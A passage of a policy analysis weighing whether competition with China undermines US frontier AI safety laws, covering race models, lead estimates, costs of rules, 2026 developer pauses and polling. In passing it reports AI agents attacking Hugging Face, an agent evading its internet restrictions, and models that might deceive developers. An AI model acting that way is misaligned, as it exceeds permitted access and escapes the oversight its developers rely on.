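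The two examples differ because restraint reduces the danger only in the first. There, a side that chooses Safe lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. In Tan's example, a side that holds back faces the same danger because its rival deploys an equally risky system. Tan's comparison leaves out the case where both sides wait, even though his model assumes that more time for safety research makes a system safer. He replies that once a race is under way, each side has to assume its rival will accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable if the disaster is severe enough.

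Tan also considers rivals that each believe they are the more careful one. If a company thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 percent, a potential disaster with a loss of 400 adds 40 to the value of going first. The more such a company fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Tan observes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their part in the race this way, but they cannot all be right about being the safest.

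Tan's two remedies change what the sides stand to win or lose. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other is to share the prize. In the illustration with a disaster loss of 400, the loser would have to receive about 47 percent of the prize.

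The state frontier laws do neither, and even Illinois's audit does not certify that a model is safe.

### When rivals can slow down together

Companies in a race make many decisions and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The firms are "pacing" if they advance together at the rate of safety research.

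The result depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and a full-speed race is not.
- In between, both are equilibria.

The boundaries depend on three quantities: the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed (g). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so both outcomes are possible when the danger is between 0.5 and 1 on the paper's scale. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and makes pacing easier to sustain.

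In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to race, slowing down alone is a mistake, though in Fudenberg and Koh's example this lowers the firm's expected payoff by only about 1.5 percent. If it expects the rival to slow down, it does better to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms can coordinate on this without government, but their result suggests that a law could achieve a lot with modest penalties in this range, since it would mainly have to convince each firm that the other was going to slow down.

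Secrecy makes this harder because developers have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they sell, so a firm could pretend to pace while racing in private. By the time its rival found out, the firm would have a lasting lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. The paper proves this for cases where the danger has an upper limit. It also suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from METR, could shorten the time a firm can race unnoticed.

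This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge increases danger, but the two models differ in how rivals can respond to each other. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns of a close competitor can respond only by cutting its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too, and that prospect discourages the rival from speeding up.

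California's law, SB 53, would not give rivals this kind of information, because what developers tell the state about internal models is confidential. A company racing in private could therefore comply fully with the law without its competitors learning anything in time.

### How much of a safety rule would competition cancel?

A lab may race because it wants to beat its rivals to a prize, or because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to separate these causes. His model follows three equal labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three.

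| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab takes full account of the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
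| The same, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the competition for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if the labs already take full account of the danger, removing the competition lowers the chance from 33 to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of that reduction. The competition's share depends on which cause is removed first because each cause makes the other worse. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65 percent of the reduction to removing the competition. When he assumes that full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent.

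His results on a single restrained lab are the most relevant to state and national laws. If one of the three labs adopts the research share from the common rule, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. So a rule that misses most competitors loses most, but not all, of its value. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

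Competition also cancels part of the benefit when safety improves at every lab. In one calculation, making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs go faster because development is safer, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. He expects competition to cancel part of the benefit of safety audits too, including those in the White House accord of September 2026, since audits would lower the risk without slowing the race.

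These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set the strength of competition to produce that half share, so the model is not evidence that competition explains how fast labs move today. The model also leaves out customer revenue during the race, which a real company might lose to a competitor with a better AI model. Comparing a rule that binds one lab with a rule that binds all of them is more useful than any single percentage.

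### How people behaved in an experimental race

Behavioural evidence on AI races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 online participants who played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it.

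Unsafe choices put the player's own winnings at risk. Depending on the group, a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that risk.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who generally disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last choice was a much better predictor of what a player would do. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

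The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but in the most detailed analyses this effect was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each player's first move. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

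The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every player had a competitor. A reckless player could also lose money but could not harm the opponent, whereas models of the AI race centre on a shared catastrophe. Heads of AI companies have advisers, shareholders and far more at stake than online volunteers do.

If the pattern is real, it supports the race objection, since people were more likely to take risks after seeing an opponent take them. But it also weakens the objection, since people were more likely to choose Safe after an opponent did, which suggests that a rule on one side could make the other more careful.

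### What the objection takes for granted

The race objection holds only if several assumptions are all true, and the two-sided example shows how sensitive it is to them. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change to the example | Fast pays only if D is below |
|---|---|
| None | 310 |
| Being Fast is twice as dangerous | 110 |
| The winner gets 70 and the loser 30 | 94 |
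| A lone Fast side wins 60% of the time, not 90% | 40 |
| Speed does not help a side win | Never |

With D at 100, Fast was always the better choice in the original example. That is no longer true if the loser gets 30 percent of the prize, or if speed gives only a small advantage.

The argument therefore depends on winner-takes-all prizes, which may not exist. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late, because they can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and know more about what customers and regulators want. AI development may also have no finishing line. If so, a company that fell a few months behind could catch up, and a safety rule would cost it some revenue instead of the whole prize. Tan would answer that general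 AI is different, because the first side to have it could prevent everyone else from catching up.

The objection also assumes that safety slows development. Askell and colleagues think it usually does, since testing takes time and money that could go into building a more capable system. But publishing a framework slows a developer far less than delaying a release, and some precautions bring in business because customers avoid products they don't trust. Current state laws mostly impose duties that take little time or money, so the objection gives little reason to expect that they would make a developer lose the race. The objection is more serious for the stronger rules that safety may require.

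The race argument also assumes that the leader is not far enough ahead to slow down for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large enough lead can choose complete safety even when its rivals are hostile. The argument therefore depends on how far ahead American developers are and how long a rule would delay them.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the example. Both sides should gain a lot from being Safe together (50 each) and lose a lot from being Fast together. A side that is Safe alone should not lose too much, and a side that is Fast alone should not gain too much. The fifth condition is trust, which is not enough when D is 100, because a side that is certain its rival will be Safe can still gain 21 by going Fast.

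The last assumption is that the rival will race whatever happens. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute this for China, which they say "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that an American attempt to win a race could provoke one, and that humanity could lose control of AI whichever country was ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, China's intentions would not affect the best American choice, because Fast would be better whatever China did. In the middle range that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the best choice would depend on China's intentions, and an American government that wrongly assumed China was racing could start a race that neither country wanted.

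## Would domestic rules cost the United States its lead over China?

When President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said there was "only going to be one winner", the United States or China, and that "we're winning by a lot" (Broadband Breakfast, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026). By September 2026 he was saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

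David Sacks applied the same idea to regulation in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. He praised Trump for cancelling President Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state rules could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" that would harm competitiveness and national security. It also warned of "regulatory arbitrage", which Abiri (2025) takes to mean that AI development will move to places with little oversight. Abiri's paper, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes all these statements.

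State rules bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes some of China's best models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Even if California could enforce SB 53 in Beijing, most of the law's duties would not apply to Z.ai because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold.

But people use this objection against very different rules. Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing a much bigger measure when he told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. Whether either measure would cost the United States its lead depends on how long it would delay American developers and how far ahead they are.

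### How far ahead are American models?

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the best American or closed models were as good as a rival's model is now. Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026) compares publicly released American and Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

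| Date and source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | Open models against the best models, overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | Open models against closed ones since January, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026, CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, overall | About 6 months |
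| July 2026, CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI included some private tests, which developers cannot train for, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also estimated, using other data, that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

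CAISI combines the results of its tests using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of answering correctly. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

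The gap also varies widely by subject. The two models scored almost the same on competition mathematics problems, at 97 and 100 percent. On abstract puzzles that are not fully public, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. In CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

AISI found a smaller gap between open and closed models on short hacking tasks than on long attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. But GLM-5.2 only matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5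 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

None of the figures in the table is a forecast of how long China will take to catch up. A six-month lag means that China is now where the American frontier was six months ago. Reaching today's American level could take China longer than six months if the latest advances are harder to copy.

### A lag in open models is not a national lead

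Epoch's comparison of open and closed models is a reasonable guide to the national gap only while the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. American companies also publish open models, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. CAISI compares the countries directly, but only using released models. If an American developer keeps a model private for five months while a Chinese developer releases its model immediately, the public gap will be five months smaller than the real one. If the Chinese developer held its model back instead, the public gap would be larger than the real one.

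A country also needs enough chips to use its models widely. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could then run about ten times as many copies to do research, write software or look for security flaws. But Chinese models are cheaper to use. AISI put the cost of one long hacking run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many customers might prefer a model six months behind at that price.

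Federal decisions about chip exports could affect the lead more than any existing safety law. In December 2025, the month Trump signed his order, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could in theory perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in about 32 hours.

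None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers' practice of renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties want the year-end defence bill to go further. Lau and colleagues report that one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

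Abiri doubts that export controls can preserve a lead. DeepSeek trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. But although the controls didn't stop China, they may still have slowed it down, since the same engineers would do even better with more chips.

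### What rules of different sizes cost

Disclosure is the cheapest kind of rule. There are few public estimates of what SB 53 costs a developer, but even a high estimate is small. A company that employed 20 people full-time on compliance, at $500,000 each per year, would spend $10 million a year, or 0.05 percent of $20 billion in revenue. The law also imposes no waiting period, so it delays a release only if the developer hasn't finished the paperwork in time.

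An annual audit like Illinois's takes more staff time, but it need not delay a release because the law does not tie the audit to one. Testing that a model must pass before release could delay it, but no state requires such testing. China does, and Abiri reports that Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed their assessment. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once officials had standardised the documents.

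American experience also suggests that testing a model and fixing a problem take weeks rather than months. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 roughly a month after its release. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, the company trained and deployed a new safeguard in less than three weeks. A harder problem, such as a model that deceives its developers, could take much longer to fix, and nobody can promise that a fix exists.

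A test before release mainly delays customers' access to a model. Unless the rule also covers internal use, the developer can keep using the model for research and start training the next one while officials test it. A one-month test would therefore make each release a month later, but the delays would not add up across models.

A limit on training works differently because it slows the research itself. If a rule slowed American progress by 10 percent and China kept its pace, the United States would lose about five weeks of its lead for each year the rule lasted. A complete pause would shorten the lead by up to a month for every month it continued.

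### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, which offers a little evidence about the effects of delays. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

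Neither pause visibly reduced the American lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The model scored 167 on Epoch's index of overall ability, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a gain of about 16 points a year and slightly faster than the trend since 2024. Anthropic released new models on September 1 and 22. In October, Epoch still found the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking.

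The nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 supports the same conclusion. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the shutdown, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as an American model from the previous December.

But these are weak tests. Astra was largely finished before OpenAI paused, so any damage would show up in later models. The companies also paused only part of their work, and other American developers carried on. OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was broader. After an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company stopped most training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported. A delay of several months at the leading developer would test the objection much better than two weeks in August.

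### Delay beside lead

The American lead is roughly four to eight months by these measurements. The table below compares that lead with delays of different lengths. It assumes that a rule delays every American developer equally, that each day of delay shortens the lead by a day, and that Chinese developers do not slow down. The delays are illustrative, except for OpenAI's two weeks.

| Rule | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
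|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that holds up a release | 1 week | 6% | 3% |
| Pause as long as OpenAI's in August | 2 weeks | 12% | 6% |
| Test before release | 1 month | 25% | 13% |
| Test, repair and second test | 3 months | 75% | 38% |
| Training 10% slower for three years | 3.6 months | 90% | 45% |
| Complete pause | 6 months | 150% | 75% |

The objection is therefore weak against disclosure and yearly audits, even if the lead is only four months. It has some force against testing before release, depending on whether officials work to a deadline and what happens when a model fails. It is strong against a long American pause or a strict, years-long limit on training. If the lead were four months, a six-month pause would put China two months ahead.

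Assuming that China would not slow down probably exaggerates these losses. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so an American pause would give them less to learn from. If half of China's progress during a pause depended on new American work, a six-month pause would shorten the American lead by three months instead of six. This effect would shrink as China caught up, because its developers would have less left to learn from American work.

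### Abiri's case against sacrificing safety for speed

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race. He argues that the policy makes sense only if three premises are true, and he rejects all of them: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first with few safeguards makes a country safer.

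Abiri argues that a lead is unlikely to last, given how quickly China has caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He thinks leads disappear because training gets cheaper, researchers change jobs and many companies publish their models.

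Some of this convergence comes from the tests, because a test can no longer show which of two models is better once both score close to 100 percent. CAISI's harder tests still found large differences in 2026. Abiri's more modest claim, that American leads last months rather than decades, fits the newer measurements. But a short lead supports both sides of the argument, because it is less worth giving up safety for and also easier to lose.

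Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress increased the regulator's funding and set deadlines. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

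The drug example supports his point that good administration saves time, but a 9.9-month review is longer than the American lead in AI, which would worry anyone concerned about China. Abiri's examples show that a well-designed rule can impose little burden. That is enough to defend the current state laws, but not a licensing system as slow as the one for drugs.

On the last premise, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes every country less safe. In the near term he expects more cyberattacks and disinformation, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Rivals would not even have to build the most dangerous systems, because they could steal or copy them. (One of his examples is wrong. He says that the weights of Llama 3 leaked, but Meta published them itself. The article he cites is about the leak of an earlier model, LLaMA, in 2023.)

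A critic could answer that American rules do not remove these dangers, because Chinese models pose them too. In ten tests, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop working attacks on software, and the model never refused. Users who download an open model can also remove its safeguards. Abiri could reply that the most capable models are still American, so American rules apply to the most dangerous abilities first and give defenders some months to prepare.

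The best answer to Abiri is that a few months could matter enormously if AI starts to speed up AI research. If research became five times faster once a model reached a certain level, an American developer that got there six months before a Chinese one would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI to write AI software may already be an early stage of this process. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

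Even then, the length of the delay would matter. A one-month test would use up five of those 30 months of progress, still a sixth of the lead, though that sixth would now be worth more. A six-month pause just before the acceleration would use up the whole lead. The danger of losing control would also be greatest when models were improving fastest, so a month of testing would be worth more too. Abiri's argument succeeds against people who oppose every safety rule because of China, but it does not show that the United States could safely stop for six months on its own.

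### China regulates AI too

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, although Sacks suggested that it would obviously not restrict its own companies as Biden's order had restricted American ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must register public AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. China is stricter than California on this point. A 2025 national standard also sets out how to test models for 31 kinds of risk.

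Zhang and colleagues conclude, however, that the Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Companies must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individuals' rights. A company could pass the assessment with a chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects but gives useful help with a biological weapon. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so they would miss a dangerous model that a laboratory used internally.

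China has started to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, mainly through guidance and voluntary promises. Its nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models' safety before release. Two months later, the government added AI security to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a summary of such tests.

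Chinese officials also worry about falling behind. Abiri notes that they dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of the 2023 rules, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. Still, a government that put winning above everything else would probably not have let Baidu wait six months. China's record undermines the claim that any American rule is a one-sided sacrifice, but it does not show that China would match an American limit on training.

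### Security rules can protect the lead

Safety rules that require developers to protect model weights from theft could prolong the American lead. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would gain in a day what might otherwise take it four to eight months. Hackers stole internal details about OpenAI's technology in 2023, though that was far less serious than the theft of a model's weights would be.

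Suppose the theft of a model would wipe out an eight-month American lead, and a rule requiring better security would delay American developers by two weeks. Considering only the lead, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 6 percentage points. With a four-month lead, the threshold is about 12 points. The thresholds might be somewhat higher in practice, because a thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, so a theft might not wipe out the whole lead.

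Locking up the weights does not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports American accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. The article suggests distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind at developing cyberattacks. CAISI based its score for Kimi K3's hacking ability on one set of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. To prevent distillation, developers have to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, which they can do without slowing their research.

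SB 53 sets no minimum standard for protecting model weights. A state or federal standard would cost developers more than disclosure does, but it would guard against the theft of weights, one of the fastest ways for China to catch up. People who oppose other safety rules because of China therefore have a reason to support this one.

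## Has fear of losing the race made regulation politically impossible?

Legislators may reject a safety rule even if it would cost developers little, sometimes because they fear that voters or donors will punish them. How feasible regulation looks also depends on whether the aim is to pass a rule, keep it or strengthen it. Three states have passed frontier laws and kept them, but strengthening them has been harder, and only Illinois has made audits compulsory.

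Keeping a law is usually easier than passing one, because a determined minority has many chances to block a change. The 60 votes usually needed in the US Senate make it harder to pass a national safety law, but also harder to pass a federal law preempting state safety laws.

### The race argument in Washington

In November 2025, President Trump urged Congress to replace state AI rules with one federal standard, warning that China would otherwise easily catch up. In his executive order against state AI laws a month later, he described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

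Trump held to this view in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several AI company heads asked for a slower pace. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) attributes his resistance to concern that China would gain an advantage.

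Trump's opposition to regulation is the best evidence that fear of losing the race has made it politically impossible, because he can veto federal laws and cites the race as his reason. He has less power over the states. White House opposition helped to stop Utah's frontier AI bill, but New York and Illinois finished their laws after his executive order against state AI laws.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

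Some investors and executives have funded campaigning for the same position through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports a federal framework instead of state rules. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. One of its early advertisements, for a Texas Republican, promoted American technology investment in the race to beat China but didn't directly mention AI (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

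The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores wrote that the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no other politician would try to regulate AI. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent with most votes counted.

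Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, backed Lasher with at least $10 million, and Governor Hochul and the district's retiring congressman endorsed him. Bores's chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known.

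The result is poor evidence that voters dislike AI rules. In its advertisements, Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for the support he received from rival committees, so voters may have turned against him for those reasons rather than over the RAISE Act. Lasher promised not to take cues from AI companies on either side.

The result could still frighten other politicians, since few want to face $8 million in hostile advertising. But they might also expect to have more than twice as much money on their side, as Bores did.

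### What voters say when they have to choose

Most Americans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey that asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent said too much.

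The question did not mention any drawbacks of regulation. Someone could answer "too little" while thinking of children's chatbots, and still oppose a rule that helped China. State laws also have less support than regulation in general. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent preferred the states and 33 percent were unsure.

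If fear of losing the race drives public opinion, support for caution should collapse once a poll question mentions the tradeoff. Several polls have tested this. Gold quotes a Gallup poll on keeping safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a poll that offered a choice between caution and staying ahead of countries like China. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), which covers Politico's survey, each report a September 2026 poll.

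| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 (Gold) | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
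| Politico, September 2026 (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, September 2026 (Stagwell) | Voters | Safe use, or competition with China | About two-thirds for safe use |

A majority still favours caution when China is mentioned, but support depends on the kind of caution. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, but a pause is more specific and demanding, and less than half supported one. Even so, Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44 percent to 40. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that respondents were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

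Many people want both safe AI and an American lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A rule that delayed American developers by a few weeks could satisfy both wishes, but a six-month American pause probably could not unless China slowed down too.

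Americans' caution also doesn't seem to depend on believing that their country is safely ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. Measurements of actual models put the United States several months ahead. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times describes, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

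People also support regulation after hearing the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults who were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still supported all five congressional proposals for AI regulation that the survey covered.

### The November elections

Public concern about AI has little political effect if people don't vote on it. In a survey of about 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*. About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor.

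Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. That may be true of AI in general, but it is much less clear for frontier safety. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. People can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without having any view on safety frameworks. The local votes against data centres were also less widespread than they sounded. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio.

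The campaign groups' records are also hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, a network that supports stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway.

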